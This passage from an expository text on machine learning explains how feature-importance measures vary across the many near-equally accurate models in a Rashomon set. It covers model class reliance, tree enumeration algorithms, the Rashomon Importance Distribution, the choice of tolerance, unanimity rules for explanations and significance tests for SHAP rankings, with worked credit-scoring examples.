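The reference is usually the best model in the class, but it can also be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is. Many later papers state the tolerance as a percentage. If the best loss is 0.20, a 5% tolerance includes models with a loss of up to 0.21.

To measure importance, Fisher and colleagues use permutation. They shuffle one feature's values among the people in the data, so that the feature carries no information about the outcome, and compare the model's loss before and after:

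$$MR_j(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with feature } j \text{ shuffled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

They call this ratio model reliance. If a model misclassifies 20% of borrowers, and 30% once their savings are shuffled, its reliance on savings is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Some papers subtract instead of dividing, which gives 0.10 here, and a difference of 0 means no reliance. A single random shuffle would add noise, so Fisher and colleagues put each borrower's savings into every other borrower's record and average the results.

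Model class reliance is the range of this measure over the Rashomon set:

$$\Bigl[\,\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR_j(f),\;\; \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR_j(f)\,\Bigr]$$

A lower bound well above 1 means that every good model in the class relies on the feature, so the class cannot reach this accuracy without it. An upper bound close to 1 means that no good model relies on the feature much, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A range that includes 1 is harder to interpret, because some good models get nothing from the feature while others may depend on it heavily. The feature is dispensable but may still be relevant to the outcome, since the models that do without it may get the same information from other features.

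Ratios below 1 can also occur. If a model predicts a higher risk of default for people with more savings when their risk is actually lower, shuffling the savings values improves its predictions. Fisher and colleagues show that such models are typically suboptimal.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how wide these ranges can be. It compares several types of model trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict loan defaults. The table shows the accuracy of four of them and their reliance on three of the 23 features.

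| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The four models differ in accuracy by less than accuracy varies across test sets, but three different features rank first in importance. Revolving debt is the most important feature for logistic regression and has no importance for the additive model. For a model class that includes all four, with a tolerance wide enough to admit them, the importance of revolving debt ranges at least from 1.00 to 1.23. The range could be much wider, since these are only four of a very large number of models.

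### Two correlated features in a linear model

For linear models with squared loss, the Rashomon set has an exact shape. Write ŵ for the coefficients with the lowest loss and Σ for the correlation matrix of the features, which all have mean 0 and variance 1. Any other coefficients w have the loss

$$L(w) = L(\hat w) + (w - \hat w)^{\top}\Sigma\,(w - \hat w)$$

The good models are those for which the last term is at most ε. They form an ellipsoid centred on ŵ, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves for least-squares and ridge regression. An appendix to *Partial Order in Chaos* derives the lowest and highest value that any weighted sum of the coefficients can take inside an ellipsoid. With a as the list of weights, the range is

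$$a^{\top}\hat w \;\pm\; \sqrt{\varepsilon\; a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a}$$

Suppose a lender's best model has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 on two features with a correlation of 0.9, and the tolerance is 0.05. Setting one coefficient's weight to 1 and the other's to 0 gives the range for the first. The term under the root is then 0.05 / (1 − 0.9²), or 0.263, so the range extends 0.51 on either side of the best value. The table gives this range and three others, with the same calculations for uncorrelated features.

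| Quantity | Best model | Range, correlation 0.9 | Range, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coefficient | 0.6 | 0.09 to 1.11 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| Second coefficient | 0.4 | −0.11 to 0.91 | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| Sum of the two | 1.0 | 0.77 to 1.23 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| First minus second | 0.2 | −0.80 to 1.20 | −0.12 to 0.52 |

Without correlation, each coefficient can move by only 0.22. With correlation, weight can shift from one feature to the other with little change in the model's predictions, because the two features usually rise and fall together. The data therefore constrain the total weight fairly tightly but only weakly constrain how it is divided between the features. The two individual ranges do not show that a low value for one coefficient requires a high value for the other. When the first is 0.09, the second has to be about 0.86.

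Only the first range excludes zero, which matches how much the loss rises when the lender drops each feature and refits. Removing the second feature raises the loss by 0.4² × 0.19, or 0.030, which is within the tolerance. Removing the first raises it by 0.6² × 0.19, or 0.068, which exceeds the tolerance. Removing both raises it by 0.95, so the lender can drop only the second feature.

These ranges are for coefficients, which can be used to calculate permutation importance. Shuffling the first feature raises the loss by 2w₁(0.96 − 0.9w₂), where 0.96 is the feature's covariance with the outcome. If the best model's loss is 0.50, shuffling adds 0.72 and gives a model reliance of 1.22 / 0.50 = 2.44. Over the whole ellipsoid, the model class reliance runs from about 1.05 to 5.2, a range that can't be inferred from the best model's 2.44 alone.

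Shuffling one of two correlated features creates unrealistic borrowers, as Kernel SHAP does when it fills in absent features. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version that measures only the information in a feature that is missing from the others. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature adds anything should use that version, because the ordinary one credits shared information to whichever feature a model uses.

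The same exchange occurs in larger problems. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saves the 1,000 best logistic regressions found for a simulated dataset with 1,000 features, each using at most ten. Among these models, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 with a similar importance score, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable. A report based on the single best model would have named only one of them.

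### Finding the good models in other classes

The Rashomon set for logistic regression has no exact formula, but it is convex, so any weighted average of two good models is also good. This makes an ellipsoid a reasonable approximation. *ElliCE* (2026) builds one from the curvature of the loss at the best fit. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) draws random coefficients around the best model, fits an ellipsoid to the good ones, and samples again from a slightly larger ellipsoid to find the edge of the set. For additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside the set.

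A variable importance cloud plots each sampled model as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature. In the two-feature example, the cloud would slope downwards, because models that rely heavily on one feature rely little on the other. Each feature's range is the cloud's projection onto that feature's axis, so the ranges alone don't show this pattern.

Decision trees need a different approach, because a small change to a tree can change its predictions abruptly. *Variable Importance Clouds* starts from the best tree and flips the predictions in its leaves until the tree is no longer nearly as accurate as the best one. All the resulting trees use the same splits to sort borrowers, so this method cannot find an accurate tree that uses other features.

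Xin and colleagues were the first to list every decision tree that scores close to the best. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and rules out large groups of trees at once. Suppose the best score is 0.30, the tolerance is 10% and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, so a tree must score 0.33 or less. Suppose also that a partly built tree has six leaves, and the leaves that are already final misclassify 28% of the records. Its score can never fall below 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34, so the algorithm discards it along with every tree that extends it. Borrowers with identical features but different outcomes raise this minimum, since any tree must get some of them wrong.

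Once the list is complete, model class reliance is the lowest and highest values on it. In a survey about coupons for bars, the two features recording how often people went to bars had the highest upper bounds and by far the highest lower bounds, so every good tree depended on them.

The list can still be enormous, with 10¹² trees for one choice of penalty and tolerance on the COMPAS data. TreeFARMS stores the trees compactly and can sample them uniformly at random. Xin and colleagues found that a 25% sample was usually enough to recover the exact range. Sampling this way works much better than refitting because TreeFARMS has already found all the trees.

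### How many trees are enough

In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) produce the trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. An analyst can stop after any number of trees without guessing a suitable tolerance beforehand.

They also tested how many trees an importance ranking needs. They resampled each of 29 datasets 20 times, ranked the features using the best 10,000 trees, and checked how closely the best tree alone and the best 100 trees reproduced that ranking. They measured a feature's importance by how much the trees' scores worsened when that feature was unavailable.

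| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features: Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 |
| Full ranking: Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The Jaccard index is one minus the Jaccard distance, and two top-five lists that differ in one feature score 0.67. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.7 means that 85% of pairs agree. One hundred trees were therefore usually enough to identify the leading features, but on 12 datasets they did not reproduce the full ranking even to a τ of 0.7.

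The test compares rankings but does not check the width of the ranges. A range depends on the two most extreme trees, which may not be among the best 100. In the linear example, the models with the most extreme coefficients lie exactly at the limit of the tolerance, so a list ordered from best to worst would reach them last.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, speed up the search for near-equally accurate trees with a newer algorithm. It quickly estimates how good a tree could become after each split and drops the split if the estimate is outside the limit. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took over 34 hours. It also handled 11 million records in 40 minutes. The algorithm may miss some trees because the estimate can be too pessimistic, but it recovered more than 98% of the trees on average for each dataset where an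 exact comparison was possible.

All these methods first turn numeric features into a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $30,000. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) searches over every possible cut-off and shows that a coarse set of questions can miss many good trees and some important features. The upper bound on a feature's importance may therefore be low only because the analyst picked poor cut-offs. On a credit dataset with about 175,000 possible cut-offs, the exact search did not finish within its limits of 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory, but an approximate version took about a minute.

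### Where only retraining is possible

Analysts can now list or approximate the good models for sparse trees, rule lists, linear and logistic regression, additive models and one specialised type of image network. They still cannot do this for ordinary neural networks. Fisher and colleagues point out that computing the importance range is an open problem wherever finding the single best model is also an open problem. A method exists for random forests, but Xin and colleagues note that it relies on the trees being grown greedily.

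For a neural network, the usual substitute is to train many copies and keep those that perform nearly as well as the best. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) did this with networks that predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it. They trained 116 networks with different random seeds, and 32 came within 5% of the best one's performance. All 100 of their boosted-tree models for the same task met the same 5% threshold, since their performance differed by less than 2%.

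Such a collection can refute the claim that every good model relies on a feature, but it cannot prove it. If one of the 32 networks ignores the feature, a good network can do without it. But even if all 32 rely on it, a network that the training procedure never reaches might not. Because the sampled models all belong to the class, their range of importance always lies inside the true range, so its lower bound may be too high and its upper bound too low. A lender that wants to claim that every good model needs a borrower's credit history has to search the whole class or prove a bound.

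### Ranges that change with the data

Even a complete list of good models describes only one dataset. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 records and listed all the good trees for each sample. Some samples had ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. The outcome depends on the second feature, X₂, but in one sample the trees' reliance on it ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so a good tree could ignore it. In another sample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree needed it. Two researchers who collected slightly different records could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both used the correct method without mistakes.

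The set of near-equally accurate trees is unstable because it includes only trees that score within a given tolerance of the best one. Resampling the data changes every tree's score, and a change in the best score also moves the cutoff. If thousands of trees score close to the cutoff, a small shift can add or remove all of them at once.

Fisher and colleagues' remedy is to widen the tolerance to allow for sampling error, as the frequentist interval of Marx and colleagues does. They add

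$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of records, B is the largest possible difference between two models' losses on one record, and δ is the accepted chance of error at each end of the range. For a classifier that is either right or wrong, B is 1. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the extra tolerance is 0.09, so a tolerance of 0.05 grows to 0.14. That could admit models with an error rate 14 percentage points above the best. With 100,000 records, the addition is only 0.009. A second correction then allows for error in measuring reliance itself. Fisher and colleagues consider the resulting intervals too wide for practical use. They rely on the bound to argue that the ordinary range is a sensible estimate, and use the bootstrap to show its uncertainty.

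### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Donnelly and colleagues combine the two sources of variation, the choice among good models and the choice of records. They draw B bootstrap samples and list the good models R_b for each. For any level of importance k, they calculate the share of each list with importance I_j of k or less for feature j, and average the shares:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in R_b : I_j(f) \le k\}|}{|R_b|}$$

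Repeating this for every k gives a full distribution. An analyst can use it to find the average importance, the range covering the middle half of the models, or the share of models with importance above zero.

Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose three samples have 10, 1,000 and 10,000 good trees, of which 2, 100 and 9,000 do not rely on income. Those shares are 20%, 10% and 90%, which average 40%. Pooling all the trees would give 83%, because most of them come from the third sample. A tree that is good in many samples counts once in each, which favours models that remain good when the data change slightly.

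To connect this distribution to the real world, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with losses similar to that of the true process also give each feature similar importance to what it has in that process. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models, among others. But the connection can be weak. In the two-feature example, allowing a difference in loss of 0.05 let the first coefficient range from 0.09 to 1.11. If one feature were an exact copy of the other, models with identical losses could give all the weight to either, and the assumption would fail. More bootstrap samples would not help, because every sample would contain both copies.

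The paper tests the method on four simulations where the true process is known. In one, the method correctly separated all the features that affected the outcome from those that did not. Four of the simpler methods also made no errors, so this was not a demanding test.

In a harder test, Donnelly and colleagues built an interval for each feature from a single training dataset, then generated 500 new datasets and calculated the true process's reliance on the feature in each. Their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while each competing method missed it almost every time for at least one feature. The competing methods either bootstrapped a single model, without accounting for other good models, or listed the good trees for one dataset, without accounting for the choice of records. This is good evidence that an interval needs to account for both. The 95% is the rate observed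 in these simulations and isn't guaranteed elsewhere, because the intervals follow a box-plot convention, extending past the middle half of the values by 1.5 times its width on each side.

They also generated 50 datasets from each process and compared the intervals from every pair, dividing the length of the overlap by the total length the two intervals covered. On the noisy datasets, the new method's intervals were more stable, with a median score of 0.69, compared with below 0.55 for model class reliance and variable importance clouds. Two intervals of equal width score 0.69 if one is shifted by about 18% of that width, and 0.55 if the shift is about 29%.

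### A gene linked to HIV

Donnelly and colleagues then applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors. Half the cells had a high viral load and half had a low one. The trees classified the cells by viral load using 100 measurements, mostly of gene activity, that the team had chosen because each was a good predictor by itself.

The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with 78.4% of the distribution above zero. No earlier work had connected it with HIV, although it is known to activate a protein that regulates the virus. Three other genes near the top had known links to HIV, which gives the ranking some credibility. Laboratory tests of a gene's function cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so even a rough shortlist is useful.

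The team used 738 bootstrap samples, a number that follows from a general bound. To be within t of the value that unlimited samples would give, with probability 1 − δ, one needs

$$B \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With t and δ both set to 0.05, this gives 738. The 78.4% is therefore probably within five percentage points of the figure that unlimited resampling of the same cells would give. It could be much further from the figure for other patients, because cells from two people provide little information about how people differ.

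The same study computed the ordinary model class reliance for LINC00486 in each sample, and the range included zero in 96.2% of them. Donnelly and colleagues treat this as a failure of the older method and describe their own result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. The older result contradicts that description, because it means that in almost every sample at least one good tree predicted well without relying on the gene. Their own result measures the share of good trees that relied on the gene, which averaged 78.4%. That is a sensible reason to investigate the gene, but it does not make the gene necessary.

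*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) considers a further problem, the influence of unmeasured variables. A list of models built from the recorded features cannot show what would change if a missing feature were available.

### The choice of tolerance

All these results depend on the tolerance ε. In the two-feature example, every good model uses the first feature when ε is 0.05. When ε is 0.07, some good models ignore it, because dropping it raises the error by 0.068. An analyst could get whichever conclusion they preferred by adjusting a number that few readers would question.

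One defence is to base the tolerance on a practical trade-off. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) describes it as the proportional increase in risk that a user would accept. A lender might decide to give up half a percentage point of accuracy for a model that is easier to explain, and then ask which features models within that margin could rely on. The range then has a clear meaning, but only for people who accept the lender's trade-off.

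*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) instead uses a statistical test, counting medical-image classifiers as equally good if the test finds no significant difference in their performance. Across all combinations of data and network type, only two models were significantly worse, both in the same combination. Under this rule, a smaller test set makes more models look equally good because the test has less power to detect differences.

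Fisher and colleagues also show that the range matches a confidence interval at a particular tolerance. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model makes the data, the 95% interval corresponds to a tolerance of 3.84/(2n). In the two-feature example with 1,000 records and a noise variance of 0.50, that is an excess squared loss of about 0.002, and the first coefficient's range is 0.6 ± 0.10, compared with 0.6 ± 0.51 at the tolerance of 0.05. The narrow range describes where the best linear model's coefficient probably lies, while the wide one describes the coefficients a lender could use if it accepted slightly worse predictions. Reporting the wide range as uncertainty about the true coefficient would overstate that uncertainty about fivefold.

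Analysts can also choose the tolerance by checking how many statements about importance still hold as it increases. However they choose it, reporting the tolerance at which a conclusion changes, such as 0.068 here, is more useful than reporting a range at a single tolerance.

### Counting models

The 78.4% figure is the share of good models that rely on this gene, not the probability that the gene matters. Reading it as a probability would require each model to be equally likely to be true, and nothing in the method supports this. A Bayesian analysis would weight the models by how well they fit and how plausible they were beforehand. The Rashomon Importance Distribution gives the best tree in a sample the same weight as one that barely qualifies.

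With many features, most models in the set barely qualify, so a count over all good models mostly reflects the least accurate ones. In an ellipsoid with d features, models whose excess loss is less than half the tolerance take up (1/2)^(d/2) of the volume. This is half of the set with two features, but only 0.1% with 20. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers. If the tolerance is small enough, the average accuracy in the set approaches the best possible accuracy minus the full tolerance as the dataset grows.

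The count also depends on how the analyst represents the models. A tree that splits on income and then savings can make the same predictions as one that splits on savings and then income, but the list contains both. Dividing income into 50 brackets instead of five creates many more trees that split on income, which can raise income's share even though the data have not changed.

The ordinary range avoids this problem because it uses only the lowest and highest importance values, which don't change when the same model is listed twice. However, one unusual model can set a bound. An analyst can report both the range, to show which values are possible, and the distribution, to show which are common, describing the distribution in terms of shares of models.

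### The class and the deployed model

The range is little help to Alice, who wants to know about the one classifier that refused her. Shuffling the savings values in that classifier's inputs would directly measure how much it relies on them. From a range of 1.05 to 5.2, she would learn only that the lender could have built good models that rely on savings to very different degrees.

The range bounds the deployed model's reliance on a feature if that model belongs to the class and its loss is within the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues stress that this holds whichever algorithm produced the model. If a lender keeps its model secret but proves that it is a linear model with nearly optimal loss, an outsider can therefore bound its reliance on each feature. The outsider learns more when the range is narrow, and almost nothing when it is wide.

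An importance range's main weakness is that it applies only to the chosen class of models. A range for linear models doesn't limit how much boosted trees can rely on a feature, even when both are equally accurate, and the FICO comparison shows how differently the two can behave. COMPAS is proprietary, so to draw conclusions about it, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class contained a good model that relied on the sensitive features as much as COMPAS does.

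Even a range that covers the deployed model describes only global importance. A feature may hardly affect the average loss over thousands of borrowers and still decide a few cases. If a record of bankruptcy is rare, shuffling it changes few predictions, so every good model's reliance on it stays close to 1. But it may be the main reason for refusing the few borrowers who have one.

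## Deciding which statements about importance to make

An importance range describes how models behave over a whole dataset, but each near-equally accurate model can also yield a list of attributions for a single borrower's prediction. There are sometimes millions of these lists, and whoever writes to the borrower needs a rule for turning them into sentences. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge and colleagues propose asserting only what is true in every model in the Rashomon set.

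### Testing a sign, an order and a place in the top k

Suppose a lender has three good models, and an applicant's Shapley values for predicted default risk are as follows. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Debt | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Savings | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

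The test for the sign of a feature's attribution uses its lowest and highest values across the models. If both are positive, the lender can say that the feature raised the predicted risk. Missed payments, debt and income pass this test, but savings do not.

To say that one feature matters more than another, the lender compares the absolute values of their attributions within each model, as with paired differences across refits. Missed payments outweigh debt and income in all three models. Debt outweighs income in every model except Model 2, so the lender does not rank debt against income.

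A feature is among the top k if every good model ranks it k or better. Debt never ranks below third, so it is in the top three. This test can support a statement about a feature even when no pairwise comparison can. For example, if one model ranks three features B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, the models disagree on the order of every pair, but both place A in the top two.

The lender can test the signs first, drop any feature whose sign is unsettled, and compare the rest in pairs. It can then draw the result as a diagram where a line runs down from a feature to one that matters less. Here, missed payments would be at the top, with lines down to debt and income but none between those two. Knowing the signs also simplifies the computation, because the difference between two absolute values becomes a weighted sum of attributions. For linear models, the lowest and highest values of such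 a sum have an exact formula. The drawback is that the diagram leaves out some true statements. For example, it omits savings, even though they matter less than debt in all three models.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in the partial order holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. It holds in a ranking by average attribution because a difference that is positive in every model has a positive average. The converse is false, since the averages in the table rank debt above income although one good model does not.

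### Why a majority is not enough

If feature A matters more than feature B in every model, and B more than C, then A matters more than C in every model, so the order given by unanimous statements is transitive. An order decided by majority rule may not be, as the following attributions from three models show.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
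| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Feature A matters more than feature B in Models 1 and 3, B more than C in Models 1 and 2, and C more than A in Models 2 and 3. A report based on what holds in most of the models would state that A matters more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

A higher threshold makes cycles rarer but does not remove them unless it is very high. No single model can rank features in a circle, so each model must contradict at least one of the m comparisons in a cycle of m features. If every comparison holds in at least a share q of the models, the contradictions add up to at most m(1 − q) per model. A cycle therefore requires

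$$m(1-q) \ge 1$$

With a threshold of 90%, ten features can still form a cycle. For a dataset with 20 features, the threshold has to exceed 95% to rule out every cycle. Even at 96% the order may not be transitive, because A could rank above B in 96% of models and B above C in 96%, while A ranks above C in only 92%. These shares also depend on how the analyst counts duplicate models, but whether the models are unanimous does not.

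### Five networks and two equal features

In a toy example with invented figures, five neural networks approximate a function of four features. Two of the features, A and B, play the same role, so nothing in the function justifies ranking one above the other. A's attribution is 0.50 in four networks and 0.30 in the fifth. B's is 0.40 in all five, and the other two features always score lower than both. The average is 0.46 for A and 0.40 for B, so a chart of the averages would show A clearly above B.

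One way to check such a ranking is ordinal consensus, which Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, apply to LIME. They fit LIME's linear model many times to resampled perturbations, and can take each output from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble. They then convert each set of coefficients to ranks. The measure itself comes from the sociologist Robert Leik. With m features, and F_r as the share of fits that place a feature at rank r or better, it is

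$$C = 1 - \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{r=1}^{m-1}\min(F_r,\,1-F_r)$$

A feature's consensus score is 1 if it has the same rank in every fit, about 0.5 if its ranks are spread evenly, and 0 if half the fits rank it first and half rank it last. On a photograph divided into eight regions, Schulz and colleagues found that consensus rose when they used more perturbations per fit, but not when they used more fits.

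In the toy example, four networks rank A first and the fifth ranks it second. Counting each network as one fit, F₁ is 0.8 and the other shares are 1, so C = 1 − (2/3)(0.2) = 0.87, which looks like strong agreement. The score is high because the fifth network ranks A only one place lower, but a one-place difference is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring features.

Ordinal consensus is therefore too optimistic a test of order, while variance can be too pessimistic. In the earlier five-refit example, the two features had wide, overlapping bands even though every refit ranked them the same way. Requiring unanimity leaves A and B unranked because the networks disagree, but ranks any pair that all five networks order the same way.

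Five networks are too few to rely on unanimity, however. As with five refits, all five would rank two equally important features in the same order 1 time in 16 by chance, so among 45 such pairs the rule would wrongly rank about three. Unanimity is convincing only when the analyst has searched the whole Rashomon set, or at least sampled many models from it.

### Choosing the tolerance by the statements that survive

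A larger tolerance can remove statements but never add any, because each extra model is another chance for disagreement. Every statement therefore has a breaking point, the tolerance at which the first model that contradicts it enters the set. For a linear model, setting one end of the range for a weighted sum of coefficients to zero gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{break}} = \frac{(a^{\top}\hat w)^2}{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a}$$

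The earlier two-feature model had best coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose one applicant is one standard deviation above average on both features, so her Shapley values equal the coefficients, and a second is two standard deviations above average on the first feature and one on the second.

| Statement | Breaking point, first applicant | Breaking point, second applicant |
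|---|---|---|
| The first feature raised the prediction | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| The second feature raised the prediction | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| The first feature mattered more | 0.002 | 0.014 |

For both applicants, the order of the reasons starts to vary between models at a much lower tolerance than the signs do. At a tolerance of 0.01, the lender could rank the two reasons for the second applicant but not for the first, although it used the same models for both.

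An analyst can also use the breaking points to choose a tolerance, for example by plotting the share of statements that still hold against the tolerance and picking the elbow, the point where the curve bends. If good models of house prices disagree at that tolerance about whether garage size raised or lowered a predicted price, the analyst would drop garage size from the order, even though an explanation from any one of those models would have given it a definite sign. This disagreement could easily arise if larger houses tend to have larger garages, because models could then shift weight between house size and garage size.

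The elbow is convenient, but it has no error rate, and its position can change if the analyst plots the tolerance on a logarithmic scale or counts a different set of statements. Publishing each statement's breaking point avoids relying on the elbow.

For linear models, sampling theory offers another choice. With normally distributed noise of known variance σ², n records and d features, the tolerance

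$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma^2\,\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}}{n}$$

makes all unanimous statements about weighted sums of the coefficients true at once with at least 95% confidence. Here χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The result is a version of the statistician Henry Scheffé's method for simultaneous comparisons. With two features, 1,000 records and a noise variance of 0.50, the tolerance is 0.50 × 5.99 / 1,000, or 0.003. Both signs survive for both applicants, but the order survives only for the second. The guarantee requires the true relationship to be linear, and it covers statements about that relationship, not about the other models a lender could have used.

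### One dissenting model, and one model class

Requiring unanimity means that a single model can rule out a statement. If debt raised an applicant's risk according to ten thousand good trees but not according to one other, the lender cannot report that it did, even if it is true. The argument for this rule is that the odd tree also predicts within the tolerance, so its accuracy gives no reason to exclude it. If the lender has another reason, it can build that into the model class, for example by admitting only models in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk, and disclose the restriction. The breaking point also distinguishes a statement that fails only at 4.9%, just below a limit of 5%, from one that already fails at 0.1%.

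Making only the statements that every model supports can leave almost nothing to report. Spieker and colleagues measured agreement among their similarly accurate driving models with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The average was 0.32 for models that used pairs of objects in a traffic scene, and 0.40 when these models predicted correctly. For graph neural networks it was 0.07, while 32 random rankings would average about 0.03. Requiring unanimity among those networks would leave most pairs of features unranked. This would accurately reflect how little the networks have in common, but it would not help someone who has to give reasons for a particular decision.

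More data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tuned up to 17 types of model on each of five datasets, kept the best three, and compared their SHAP values as the training set grew from 16 records. Explanations varied widely below 128 records, and the models agreed more as data increased. The study's measures average the similarity between models, so a score could be high even if one model disagreed with the others. More data will not always produce full agreement either, because Thackshanaramana's proof shows that linear and tree-based models can keep disagreeing when features interact.

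Good models from one class can also agree on an attribution that is wrong. For example, linear models cannot represent an interaction, so all the good ones may misdescribe it in the same way. Laberge and colleagues apply their method to additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, for which they can search the Rashomon set. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes a sampler that accepts any reference model and loss function and returns a small set of good models with diverse attributions. Such a sample is an efficient way to find a good model whose attributions differ from the others, but it cannot prove that all good models agree.

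Searching several classes of model would not show what causes an outcome either. If income is missing from the data, models in every class may use postcode in its place. The statement that postcode raised the predicted risk would then be true of all the models, but it would not show that moving house would change anyone's chance of default.

### Ranking tests with a controlled error rate

Unanimity addresses disagreement between models. When the disagreement comes from sampling within one model, as in Alice's changing top three, an analyst can test whether the observed order would persist with unlimited sampling. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes tests that limit the chance of a wrong claim to a chosen level α.

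The difficulty is that the analyst picks the leading feature after seeing the results, and a feature can lead partly because its sampling error happened to be large. Their test corrects for this selection. In the common case where the runner-up is the only close rival, it reduces to requiring

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two attributions. For α = 0.05, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference, whereas a one-sided test of two features chosen in advance would need only 1.64.

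Two procedures build on this test. One confirms the first rank, then the second, and so on until a test fails, and reports only the ranks confirmed by then. The other tests whether the top k features are the right set, in any order, by comparing each of them with every feature outside the set.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on SHAP values for neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 runs per input. In all 60 combinations of dataset, method, procedure and error level, the highest error rate for any input stayed within the limit. They counted a run that confirmed nothing as free of error, so the rates do not measure how often the procedures gave a useful answer. On German Credit at α = 0.05, the procedure failed to confirm even the leading feature for more than 25% of inputs. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, rising to two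 at α = 0.2. An older method by Neuhof and Benjamini, which corrects for the number of pairwise comparisons, tended to confirm fewer ranks.

Unlike a dispute between good models, an unconfirmed rank may only need more computation. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual sampled contributions, the number of samples required for each feature is about

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}\right)^2 (s_1^2+s_2^2)$$

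With both standard deviations at 0.2 and α = 0.05, a gap of 0.10 requires about 31 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 3,070. The analyst can't just keep adding samples and repeating the ordinary test until the result is significant, because each repeat adds another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm discards the old samples for the two features and draws new ones. Their SPRT-SHAP algorithm keeps all the samples but uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks.

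Confirming the set of top features takes less evidence than confirming their order. For the top five features, SPRT-SHAP failed to confirm the full order for every input in nine of ten settings, but it confirmed the set in all ten. A lender that has to list a few reasons without ranking them could therefore use the set test and avoid gathering the extra evidence needed to confirm an order.

The choice of attribution method also affects how reliable a ranking is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that SHAP's rankings are generally more reliable than LIME's, and that rankings from DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, are sometimes close to a random baseline.

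Other ranking methods have guarantees that apply beyond one trained model. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) describes RAMPART, which ranks features on many small random subsets of the records and features and combines the results. Its guarantee of recovering the true order assumes that no feature in the top k ties with another. The two equal features in the toy example would violate that assumption if they were in the top k, and RAMPART would order them arbitrarily.

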